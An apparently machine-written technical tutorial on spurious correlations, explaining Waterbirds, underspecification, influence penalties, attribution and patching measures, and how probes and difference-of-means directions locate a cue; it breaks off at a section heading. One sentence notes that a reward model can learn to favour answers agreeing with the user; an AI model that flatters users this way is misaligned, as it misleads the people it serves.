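# Using measures of internal influence to train models away from spurious correlations

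## What does it mean for a model to rely on a spurious correlation?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the right answer that holds in the training data, even though the feature is not a reason for the answer. A model can rely on this link to score well, then fail on inputs where it doesn't hold. The standard example is a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Gulls and ducks mostly appear in front of water, and woodland birds in front of trees, so the classifier can label most photographs correctly from the background alone. The same classifier labels a duck standing in a forest as a landbird.

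Similar failures occur in medicine and in language models. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network had learned to use a metal token that technicians place on the patient, because both the token's position and the rate of pneumonia differ between hospitals. A reward model (a model trained on preferences to score a chatbot's answers) can learn to favour answers that agree with the user. One way to address the problem is to find the part of the model that carries the unwanted feature, measure how strongly that part affects the output, and train the model to make the effect small.

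A *spurious cue* is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not a reason for it, so the correlation may not hold elsewhere. A *core feature* is one that the model is meant to use. Which is which depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that if the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would be spurious, even though the images would be the same. In statistics, "spurious" means non-causal, but Bell and Wang found very few machine-learning papers that rely on a causal definition. Researchers mostly judge a correlation by whether it is relevant to the task, generalises to new data, resembles what a human would use, or does harm. Somebody therefore has to decide that a cue is unwanted before any training method can act on it.

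### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset in which the cue is under the experimenter's control. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds went onto water and 95% of the landbirds onto land. Bird and background together define four groups, whose training sizes Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) list in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*:

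| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of these 4,795 images (95%) and wrong on the other 240. Average accuracy obscures this failure, so researchers compute accuracy separately for each of the four groups and report the lowest figure, called *worst-group accuracy*, which is zero for this classifier.

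Real classifiers fall somewhere in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, in the ordinary way and got 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% in the worst group. The same network classified essentially all its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the problem was not visible in its training accuracy. It had probably memorised the exceptions.

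Low worst-group accuracy is a symptom of reliance on the background, but it could have other causes, such as the small number of waterbirds in training. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained and tested a network on birds against plain grey. It reached 95.5% accuracy in its worse class, so rarity and hard-to-recognise birds account for only a few points of lost accuracy. Their ordinary training run with the 95% split gave 73.8% rather than 60.0%, which suggests some caution in comparing figures across papers. The dataset also contains some wrong labels, as Hill and colleagues note, so small differences near the top of the scale mean little.

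### Underspecification

Ordinary training produces such a classifier even though the bird is visible in every picture, partly because the training data do not single out one solution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Those models may use different features, which the held-out test would not reveal. In image, text and medical systems, they found that changing an arbitrary choice such as the random seed left the held-out score about the same but changed behaviour on tests designed to probe particular features.

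They separate this from a harder case, in which the cue predicts the label better than anything else available. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that is absent from the image, so the most accurate model on that data has to use the ink, and removing it lowers accuracy on similar data. In an underspecified problem, some possible model ignores the cue and is just as accurate, so training only has to be steered towards that model. Waterbirds is close to underspecified, since the bird alone nearly always determines the label.

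More data of the same kind will not steer a model toward the core feature. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) proves this with two binary features. The first agrees with the label nine times in ten in every environment, while the second always agrees with it in one environment and never in another. Only a predictor that uses the first feature beats chance in both environments. If the features swap roles, only a predictor that uses the second does. No single predictor beats chance in all the environments that the two cases allow, so some knowledge of which feature is the core one has to come from outside the data.

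### The parts of a model

A neural network computes in stages called *layers*. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the list it produces for a given input is the *activation* at that layer. An activation of 384 numbers is a point in a 384-dimensional space, and a *direction* in that space is a fixed pattern of change across the numbers. Directions often correspond to concepts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats the classic example from word representations, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". In a bird classifier, the background direction is the way the activation changes when the same bird is shown on water instead of land.

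The *readout* is the part of the model from the chosen layer onwards that turns the activation into a score, such as the score for "waterbird". The *loss* measures how wrong the model's outputs are on the training examples. The *gradient* of the loss gives, for each adjustable weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Training moves the weights in many small steps in the direction that lowers the loss.

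A toy model with two numbers shows how these parts produce the failure. Let the activation consist of a bird coordinate $b$ and a background coordinate $g$, each $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, and let the readout be

$$s = w_b\, b + w_g\, g,$$

where a positive score means "waterbird". Suppose that every training waterbird is on water and every landbird on land. Then $b = g$ in every example, $s = (w_b + w_g)\,b$, and the loss depends only on the sum of the two weights. The weight pairs $(3, 0)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(1.5, 1.5)$ fit the training data equally well. For a waterbird on land, where $b = 1$ and $g = -1$, they give scores of $3$, $-3$ and $0$.

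The pair of weights that training reaches depends on the gradient. If both weights start at zero, they receive the same gradient and grow together, so the waterbird over land scores zero. Suppose instead that the background shows up more strongly in the activation, so that $g$ takes the values $+2$ and $-2$. The gradient on $w_g$ is then twice that on $w_b$, so $w_g = 2w_b$ at every step, and the waterbird over land scores $w_b - 4w_b = -3w_b$. The classifier is confidently wrong, even though the bird coordinate alone would give the right answer. Real networks are more complicated, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* collects similar explanations, in which training tends to settle on whichever feature is easier to learn or less noisy.

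### Presence and reliance

In the toy model, the activation contains the background coordinate whatever the value of $w_g$, so we need to distinguish a cue's presence from the model's reliance on it. *Presence* is how well the cue can be read from the model's activations or outputs. *Reliance* is how much the output would change if the cue changed and all else stayed the same.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that screens résumés to illustrate the difference between representing a feature and relying on it. The model may well represent the applicant's gender, and that alone does no harm. It relies on gender if the same résumé would get a different score with only the gender changed. Similarly, the bird classifier relies on the background if it would label the same bird differently against another background.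 Both tests are counterfactual. Someone reading the résumé can see that it mentions gender but can't tell whether the score depends on it, because the model's own computation determines that.

Testing whether a concept is present in a model is easier than testing whether the model uses it. The usual tool is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a concept from activations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes the procedure for a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers freeze the model, feed it sentences, and train a separate classifier to predict from the activations whether the main verb is in the past or present tense. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about tense, but this doesn't show whether the model uses tense for its judgements. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also say in *Understanding AI from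 the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, that probes do not generally give causal evidence about what a concept does in the computation.

A model can represent a feature well and still barely use it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which background and label always agreed. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but it reached 94% when the same kinds of birds appeared on plain grey. The network represented the birds nearly as well as one trained on balanced data, but the background outweighed them in the final score. In a companion experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the cue and a harder picture to classify, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. When cue and label agreed perfectly during training, worst-group accuracy was 0%, yet a probe could still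 distinguish coats from dresses with high accuracy using the last layer. The probe did much worse when the lower pictures were cars and trucks. By the same logic, detecting a spurious cue with a probe is not by itself evidence that the model relies on it.

Researchers can sometimes measure a model's reliance on a cue directly by changing the cue in the input. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a small pattern to a few training images of one class. After training, they added the pattern to test images and measured how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than a set threshold. With one of their noise patterns, three marked images among 50,000 or more were enough to clearly raise this rate, so models can learn even rare cues. The method works because the experimenters can add the pattern while leaving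 the rest of the image nearly untouched. Gender in a résumé is much harder to edit cleanly because it is spread over names, pronouns, schools and hobbies. That difficulty is one reason to change the cue inside the model instead, along a direction in its activations.

### Why the usual remedies need counterexamples

Most established remedies work on the data. One is to balance the groups by discarding examples from the large ones or giving more weight to the small ones. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that this matches more elaborate methods. A related method, group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst. Sagawa and colleagues combined it with strong regularisation, which keeps the network from fitting its training data perfectly, and raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to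 about 85%. Last-layer retraining takes less computation. Kirichenko and colleagues keep the trained network and refit only its final layer on a small set in which all four groups are equally large. Hill and colleagues later attributed its success mainly to the better balance of the groups in the retraining set.

All of this depends on having images in which the bird and background don't match, and usually on knowing which images those are. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that this need for group labels is an obstacle in practice, since labelling by hand is often infeasible. They also found that choosing between models becomes unreliable when the validation data contains very few counterexamples. That is a serious problem if Idrissi and colleagues are right that group information matters most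 when choosing between models.

When the cue and label coincide in every training example, the remedies cannot work, because they need examples in which the two disagree. In Waterbirds, two of the four groups are then empty, so reweighting cannot affect them. A background-only classifier already gets even the worst remaining group right, and no balanced set can be drawn from such data for retraining. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) tests a version of Waterbirds altered in this way and predicts that ordinary training and group DRO will fail on it. On a similar version with 2,066 training images, Fel and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 51.6% from ordinary training of DINOv2, a large pretrained image network.

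The missing information can also be a description of the cue. Fel and colleagues found the background direction using 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, without needing bird labels for them. This still requires extra images, but they only have to show how changing the background affects the model's internal state, and the training set can stay as it is.

### The general objective

The statement about the cue enters training as an extra term in the loss:

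$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda\,\omega(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes all the model's weights and $\mathcal{R}$ the ordinary task loss. The *influence penalty* $\omega$ is zero when the internal component that carries the cue has no measured effect on the output, and it grows with that effect. The *penalty strength* $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task loss.

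In the toy model, the influence of the background is the weight $w_g$, and $\omega$ can be $w_g^2$. The task loss depends only on the two coordinates' combined score. Moving weight from the background to the bird while keeping that score fixed lowers the penalty without changing the task loss. Any positive $\lambda$ therefore favours relying on the bird, even when the data contain no counterexamples.

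With a cue like the surgeon's ink, lowering $\omega$ raises $\mathcal{R}$, and $\lambda$ sets the rate at which one is traded for the other. The aim can also be written as a constraint: minimise the task loss subject to $\omega$ staying below some tolerance $\varepsilon$. As Fel and colleagues note, a finite $\lambda$ need not enforce such a constraint exactly, so training can end with some measured influence left over.

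## How is the influence of an internal component on the output measured?

In the toy model, the influence of the background is the weight $w_g$. In a real network, the readout may have many layers, so no single weight gives this influence. Researchers therefore either differentiate the readout or change something inside the model and measure how the output changes.

Let $z$ be the activation at the chosen layer and $s(z)$ the readout's score. Let $v$ be a unit vector along which the activation changes when the cue changes. The next section covers how to find $v$. The inner product $a = \langle z, v\rangle$ is the activation's *coordinate* along $v$, and $z_{\setminus v} = z - a v$ is the same activation with that coordinate set to zero.

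### Measures along a direction

Fel and colleagues collect seven measures of how strongly the score depends on this coordinate. Most come from work on which pixels matter to an image classifier, and the same formulas also apply to a direction inside the network.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $\langle \nabla s(z), v\rangle$ |
| Gradient × input | $a\,\langle \nabla s(z), v\rangle$ |
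| Integrated gradients | $a\int_0^1 \langle \nabla s(z_{\setminus v} + \alpha a v), v\rangle\, d\alpha$ |
| SmoothGrad | $\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\,\langle \nabla s(z+\eta), v\rangle$ |
| Added noise | $s(z + \xi v) - s(z)$ |
| Deletion | $s(z) - s(z_{\setminus v})$ |
| Swap | $s(z_{\setminus v} + \tilde a v) - s(z)$ |

The gradient along $v$ is the rate at which the score changes as the activation starts to move in that direction. It does not account for how far the cue moves the activation. Gradient × input multiplies this slope by the coordinate to roughly estimate how much the coordinate contributes to the score. The estimate is exact if the slope is constant from zero to $a$. Integrated gradients averages the slope over that path, so it does not need this assumption. SmoothGrad averages the slope over many copies of the activation, each with a little random noise $\eta$ added in every direction.

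The last three measures need no gradient, because each is the difference between the readout's outputs before and after a change to the activation. Added noise shifts the activation along $v$ by a random amount $\xi$. Deletion sets the coordinate along $v$ to zero. A swap replaces that coordinate with $\tilde a$, the coordinate of another example. For instance, it could replace the background coordinate of a photograph of a duck in a forest with that of a photograph of a lake, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

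Integrated gradients and deletion give the same number. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the score changes at the rate $a\,\langle \nabla s, v\rangle$, so integrating that rate gives the total change, $s(z) - s(z_{\setminus v})$. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) uses the same identity for whole components of a network. Integrating the gradient from a component's average activation to its actual one gives the effect of replacing it with the average, apart from the error of using finitely many steps. For a single known direction, integrated gradients takes more computation than deletion to get the same result.

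Deletion has its own weakness because it sets the component to zero, which may not be a natural value. In the toy model, for example, a background coordinate of zero represents neither water nor land. A swap avoids this problem by using only values that occur in real examples.

### Readouts that are affine

A readout is *affine* if it has the form $s(z) = \langle w, z\rangle + \beta$, with a fixed weight vector $w$ and a constant $\beta$. Its gradient is $w$ everywhere. Write $k = \langle w, v\rangle$ for the weight along $v$. The seven measures then reduce to simple multiples of $k$:

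- gradient and SmoothGrad equal $k$;
- gradient × input, integrated gradients and deletion equal $a k$;
- added noise equals $\xi k$;
- a swap equals $(\tilde a - a)k$.

To score a whole dataset, Fel and colleagues average the squared measure over examples, so that positive and negative effects can't cancel. The averages are $k^2$ for the first pair, $\mathbb{E}(a^2)\,k^2$ for the next three, $\sigma^2 k^2$ for noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $2\,\mathrm{Var}(a)\,k^2$ for swaps with a randomly chosen partner. If the coordinate varies between examples and $\sigma > 0$, every factor in front of $k^2$ is positive, so each average is zero exactly when $k = 0$, i.e. when the readout puts no weight on the cue direction.

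We can check this on the waterbird over land from the toy model, where $b = 1$ and $g = -1$. With weights $(1.5, 1.5)$, its score is 0. The gradient along the background is 1.5, the deletion effect is $0 - 1.5 = -1.5$, and swapping in a water background changes the score by $3 - 0 = 3$. With weights $(3, 0)$, all three measures are zero. The measures distinguish two models that the training loss could not, because they change $g$ while holding $b$ fixed.

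### A case where the measures disagree

Most readouts are not affine. The usual building block is a *ReLU*, a unit that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Take

$$s = \max(0,\; c + 2u - 1),$$

where $c$ is the coordinate of the core feature and $u$ that of the cue, and consider an example with $c = 0.2$ and $u = 0.3$. The expression inside the ReLU is $0.2 + 0.6 - 1 = -0.2$, so the score is 0. A small change in $u$ leaves it at 0, so the gradient is 0. Deleting $u$ lowers the inner value to $-0.8$, and the score is still 0. Gradient × input and integrated gradients are 0 as well. But if we swap in $u = 1$ from another example, the inner value becomes $0.2 + 2 - 1 = 1.2$, and the score rises from 0 to 1.2.

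The score starts to respond only when $u$ passes 0.4, and neither the gradient nor the deletion tests values that high. The random measures give intermediate values. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 along $u$ pushes $u$ past the threshold in about 16% of draws. SmoothGrad with the same amount of noise in both coordinates gives about 0.37, whereas the slope above the threshold is 2.

Gradients can also miss an effect that deletion finds. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, gives the example of $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises steeply from 0 and then flattens. At $x = 1$, removing the feature changes the output by 0.993, but the gradient is only 0.034 because the output has almost stopped rising. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also warns that a gradient-based score for a component of a language model is small where the gradient is close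 to zero, however much the activation matters.

Of the seven measures, the swap comes closest to measuring reliance as defined earlier. If other examples have $u = 1$, the model relies on the cue at this example, and the zero gradient is misleading. But the swap's accuracy depends on the direction $v$. For example, it measures reliance on gender in a résumé only if moving along $v$ changes gender and nothing else in the résumé's representation.

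Averaging over a dataset reduces the disagreement. At an example with $c = 0.2$ and $u = 1$, the gradient along $u$ is 2, so a dataset with many such examples would have a clearly positive average gradient. The gradient is most likely to be misleading when nearly all training examples lie on the flat part.

### TCAV: counting signs

An older summary of a whole dataset keeps only the sign of each gradient. In 2018 Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues proposed *TCAV*, short for testing with concept activation vectors. Take a set $X$ of examples from one class, such as photographs of zebras, and a direction $v$ for a concept, such as stripes. The TCAV score is the share of examples in which moving towards the concept would raise the class score:

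$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X : \langle \nabla s(z(x)), v\rangle > 0\}\right|}{|X|}.$$

A TCAV score of 0.9 means that the gradient along "stripes" is positive for nine zebra photographs in ten. The score is easy to interpret, but it ignores the size of the gradient. If the gradient is $0.001$ on 90 photographs and $-5$ on the other ten, TCAV is still 0.9, although the concept lowers the class score on average. For an affine readout, the gradient is $k$ on every example, so TCAV is 1 when $k$ is positive and 0 when $k$ is zero or negative. A TCAV score of 0 can therefore mean either that the concept has no effect on the class score or that it lowers it.

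### Activation patching and the indirect effect

Sometimes researchers suspect that a model relies on a spurious correlation through a whole component rather than a direction. In a *transformer*, the standard design for language models, the main components are *attention heads*, which move information between word positions, and *MLP blocks*, which process each position separately. *Activation patching* measures a component's influence by replacing its activation on one input with its activation on another and measuring how much the output changes.

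The idea comes from *causal mediation analysis*, a branch of statistics that studies the intermediate variables through which a cause acts. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) explain it in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their health. The drug therefore affects their health both directly and indirectly through the aspirin, which is called the *mediator*. In a language model, the mediator can be an attention head or a neuron.

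Their running example is the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. After they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio was about 13.1. The *total effect* is the proportional change, $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$. To find how much of this passes through one attention head, a researcher would:

1. run the model on the "man" prompt and store the head's activation;
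2. run it on the "nurse" prompt, but overwrite the head's activation with the stored one;
3. compare the output with that of the ordinary "nurse" run.

The difference is the head's *indirect effect*. To measure the *direct effect*, one changes the word but keeps the head's activation as it was. Vig and colleagues found that a small part of the network accounted for much of the gender effect, and that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total, which is surprising in a non-linear model.

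In the notation of Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods, the indirect effect of a mediator $h$ on an output metric $m$ is

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid h = h_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(h = h_2)),$$

where $h_1$ is the value that the mediator takes naturally on the input $x$, $h_2$ is the replacement, and "do" means that the researcher forces the value. The replacement can come from another input, from an average over many inputs, or it can be zero. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reserves the word "patching" for the first of these and calls the other two *ablation*. In these terms, the swap measure is patching restricted to one coordinate, and deletion is zero ablation of one coordinate.

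Patching includes a component's effects through later layers, which can greatly change its measured influence. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, compares patching effects with a simpler score, the amount each component adds directly to the final reward. Across 64 components, the correlation between the two rankings was at most 0.3 for each of six kinds of preference, and negative for three of them. In one model, the last MLP block made the largest direct contribution (5.6 reward units), while patching the first MLP block had the largest effect (30.3 units). These figures are rough because the test used only one pair of answers for each kind of preference, but they show that early components can strongly affect the reward by changing what later ones compute.

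Patching components one at a time can also miss effects that only appear in combination. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that a complete account of $n$ components would require intervening on every subset of them, which means $2^n$ runs of the model.

### How well gradients predict real interventions

Even one run per component is expensive when a model has thousands of components. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together from a gradient. If a component has activation $h$ on one input and $h'$ on the other, the estimate is

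$$\hat\Delta = \langle \nabla_h s,\; h' - h\rangle,$$

the slope of the score multiplied by the change that patching would make. It has the same form as gradient × input, with the other input's activation in place of zero. Since patching gives the true answer, researchers can check the estimate against it, and the results vary a great deal.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that gradient estimates for the connections between components accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were on average about twice as large as those effects. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways the estimate can miss components with real effects. In one, separate effects of the same component cancel out in the gradient.

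Gradient estimates of patching effects seem to be least reliable for MLP blocks. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested several models on sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, and the model has to name the recipient. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the gradient estimate and the patching effect was 0.006. When they changed the rules for passing gradients back through the non-linear layers, the correlation rose to 0.956 without requiring more computation. Arora and colleagues also found that weaker gradient methods disagreed with stronger ones about MLP blocks but not about attention heads.

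Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, ran a broader test on 14 model-task combinations, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error of the gradient estimate was between 7.41% and 68.65% of the range of real effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its real effect but 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. The main source of error was the curvature of the rest of the network after the component, and a correction that includes this curvature usually helped. On the recipient task in GPT-2, it cut the error from 18.07% to 12.00%, and to 2.97% when they split the change into five steps. The correction can also overshoot. On the same task in Pythia-410M, a single-step correction raised the error from 22.34% to 47.48%.

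A few components may account for most of the error in attribution patching. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in an example on GPT-2. The errors also tended to recur from prompt to prompt. The paper's method measures some effects exactly and uses the errors found there to correct the other estimates. It cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual questions in two models, but raised it by 52% on the recipient task in one of them.

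Estimates of patching effects that are accurate in one model may be inaccurate in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated and real patching effects in two robot-control systems that take instructions in words. The correlation between them was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5.

Tests that move the activation along one chosen direction are closer to what an influence penalty needs, and their results are more encouraging. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), the rank correlation between a signed gradient score and the effect of actually moving the activation along the same direction was 0.99 on mathematics questions and 0.93 on health questions. According to the paper, such agreement may partly reflect the choice of direction.

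In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested directions from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites activations as combinations of thousands of features, each with its own direction. They switched off one feature at a time in four pairings of a language model with an autoencoder. Among the features whose removal changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the change in 91–97% of cases. The slope of a linear probe fitted from each feature's activation to the output predicted the sign correctly in only 17–35% of cases.

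The toy model shows one way such a probe can fail. Suppose the weights are $(3, 0)$, so the model ignores the background. Since $b = g$ in every training example, the score always equals $3g$, and regressing it on the background gives a slope of 3, even though the background's true influence is zero. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves the activation in a direction in which the observed data never vary on their own, no statistic of those data can determine its effect. The gradient can still measure this effect because it is calculated from the model's own computation.

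Integrated gradients should estimate the effect of deleting a component better than a plain gradient does, but they equal that effect only when the integration path changes the same thing as the deletion. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, trained a small module that edits a model's activations at every word position. They scored the edits with integrated gradients, then removed selected edits one at a time. Over ten edits per text, the median rank correlation between score and effect was 0.58 in one model and 0.68 in another. This was better than ranking edits by size (0.36 and 0.53), but far from exact. Their path scales all the edits together, whereas each test removes only one, so there is no reason to expect the scores to equal the measured effects.

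A gradient predicts fairly reliably whether a small change along a known direction will raise or lower the output, but it is much less reliable for predicting how large an effect replacing a whole component will have. A researcher who trains a model to lower a gradient score should therefore also check the result by actually swapping or patching the component.

### Cost and use in training

The compute requirements below are for one input, or one pair of inputs for patching. A forward pass computes the output, and a backward pass computes gradients. Measures along a direction require rerunning only the readout, since the layers before it are unaffected.

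| Measure | Passes | Can training use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Yes, by differentiating a gradient |
| Integrated gradients, $m$ steps | $m$ forward, $m$ backward | Yes, by differentiating $m$ gradients |
| SmoothGrad, $n$ draws | $n$ forward, $n$ backward | Yes, by differentiating $n$ gradients |
| Added noise, deletion, swap | 2 forward | Yes, with ordinary training |
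| TCAV | 1 forward, 1 backward per example | No |
| Activation patching, $N$ components | $N + 2$ forward | Yes, with ordinary training |
| Attribution patching, $N$ components | 2 forward, 1 backward | Yes, by differentiating a gradient |

Training a model to lower a score requires the score's derivative with respect to the model's weights. Scores based on added noise, deletion, swaps or patching are differences between ordinary outputs, so the usual backward pass can compute this derivative. A gradient score is already a derivative, so training on it requires the derivative of a derivative, known as *double backpropagation*. Fel and colleagues explain that the software records the first backward pass and then runs a second one through it, without building the full matrix of second derivatives. Alternatively, *forward-mode differentiation* computes the slope along $v$ during the forward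 pass, so only one backward pass is needed. TCAV is unsuitable for training because it is a count, which a small change in the weights usually leaves unchanged, so its derivative is usually zero.

A differentiable measure can still have a zero derivative with respect to the weights, in which case training on it has no effect. In the ReLU example, the squared gradient and the squared deletion effect are both zero and stay zero when the weights change slightly. The squared swap effect is $1.2^2 = 1.44$. Its derivative with respect to the weight on $u$ is $2 \times 1.2 \times 1 = 2.4$, so training to reduce it lowers that weight. The choice of measure also affects how training changes the earlier layers' processing of the cue, which a later section discusses.

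The compute that gradients save matters most when there are many components to search. Zhang and Wang estimate that on models of 8 billion parameters or more, running integrated gradients with ten steps for every attention head takes about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. But an influence penalty usually concerns one direction that the researcher has already found. A deletion or swap along that direction takes only one extra pass through the readout, so there is much less reason to approximate.

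## How is an unwanted cue located inside a model?

To locate a cue, someone has to supply examples or a description of it. A statistical procedure then turns these into a direction in the model's activations.

### What someone has to supply

The most laborious option is a *pixel mask*, which marks the region of each image that the cue occupies. Training can then penalise the model's sensitivity to those pixels, without using a direction inside the model. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Hope to Safety* that this only works if the cue has a location, and they tested two cues that don't. In hand X-rays for estimating a child's bone age, they brightened some of the images of one class. In photographs of skin lesions, they hid a message in the least significant bits of the pixel values, where people can hardly see it. A mask for either cue has to cover the whole image, including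 the bones or the lesion. In one network, training with such masks left accuracy on brightened X-rays unchanged at 49.8%, while penalising a direction for brightness raised it to 77.7%.

Finding a direction for the cue requires only one label per image, for whether the cue is present. However, the cue must not be correlated with the class in the labelled images. In the toy model, where $b = g$ in every training example, the average activation is $(1, 1)$ for water and $(-1, -1)$ for land. The difference is $(2, 2)$, which represents the bird and the background equally. A readout with no weight along this direction has $w_b + w_g = 0$, so it gives every training image a score of zero. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing images with and without the cue inside a single class, or by labelling a small extra set in which cue and class vary independently.

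*Matched pairs* show the same example with and without the cue, so even class labels are unnecessary. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels what the two versions share, which is why 64 birds on two backgrounds were enough for Fel and colleagues. Pairs require a cue that is easy to edit, unlike gender in a résumé.

These options require somebody to have already noticed the cue. If nobody has, the researcher can list candidate concepts, supply example images of each, and test which ones the model uses.

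The researcher also has to choose a layer. Simple concepts such as colours tend to appear in early layers, and more abstract ones nearer the output. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer (the last layer that still processes the image region by region), but they consider the best choice an open question.

### Detecting a cue and changing it

Given labelled activations, one can train a linear probe to detect the cue and use its weights as the direction. This was the usual way to find directions for TCAV. The main alternative is the *difference of means*, the average activation with the cue minus the average without it. The two directions generally differ, because the probe's weights are chosen to detect the cue as well as possible, while the difference of means measures how the activation changes with the cue.

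Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explained this distinction for brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where in the brain a function originates, whereas a brain–computer interface for a paralysed patient mainly needs to detect the patient's mental state, using whatever combination of signals works best.

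An example with two coordinates shows how the directions come apart. Let

$$z_1 = t + e_1, \qquad z_2 = e_2,$$

where $t$ is $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for land. The noise terms $e_1$ and $e_2$ are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For instance, $z_2$ might track the brightness of the photograph, which also affects $z_1$. Changing the background from land to water moves the activation by $(2, 0)$. The noise averages out, so the difference of means is also $(2, 0)$.

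A probe can do better at detection by using $z_2$, even though $z_2$ on its own contains no information about the background. It reveals much of the noise in $z_1$, so subtracting a multiple of it makes the background easier to see. The best combination is $z_1 - 0.8\,z_2$. Its average is still $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, but its noise variance is

$$1 - 2(0.8)(0.8) + 0.8^2 = 0.36,$$

which is a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 1. Detection accuracy rises from 84% to 95%. The probe's direction is therefore $(1, -0.8)$, about 39° away from the direction in which the activation actually moves.

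A least-squares probe points along $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference of means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is the same direction as $\Delta$ when the noise has the same variance in every direction, which is unlikely in a real network.

The difference matters when training penalizes influence along the probe's direction. Take the readout $s = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2$. Changing the background from land to water changes the score by $2w_1$, so the background has no effect exactly when $w_1 = 0$. But the measured influence along the probe's direction is proportional to $w_1 - 0.8\,w_2$. The penalty would therefore be zero for weights $(0.8, 1)$, even though changing the background shifts the score by 1.6, and nonzero for weights $(0, 1)$, where the background has no effect on the score.

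Unequal feature scales cause a similar error. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) multiplied the coordinate that carried the cue by 1,000. The probe's weight on that coordinate shrank in proportion, which turned the probe's direction towards the noise. The difference of means still pointed along the cue. Rescaling the features before fitting the probe helps, but researchers often skip this step.

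A sparse autoencoder has two directions for every feature, one for detecting the feature and one for changing the activation. The encoder uses the first to compute how active the feature is, and the decoder uses the second to add the feature back into the activation. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend the decoder's direction for penalties and the encoder's for monitoring.

### How much the choice of direction matters

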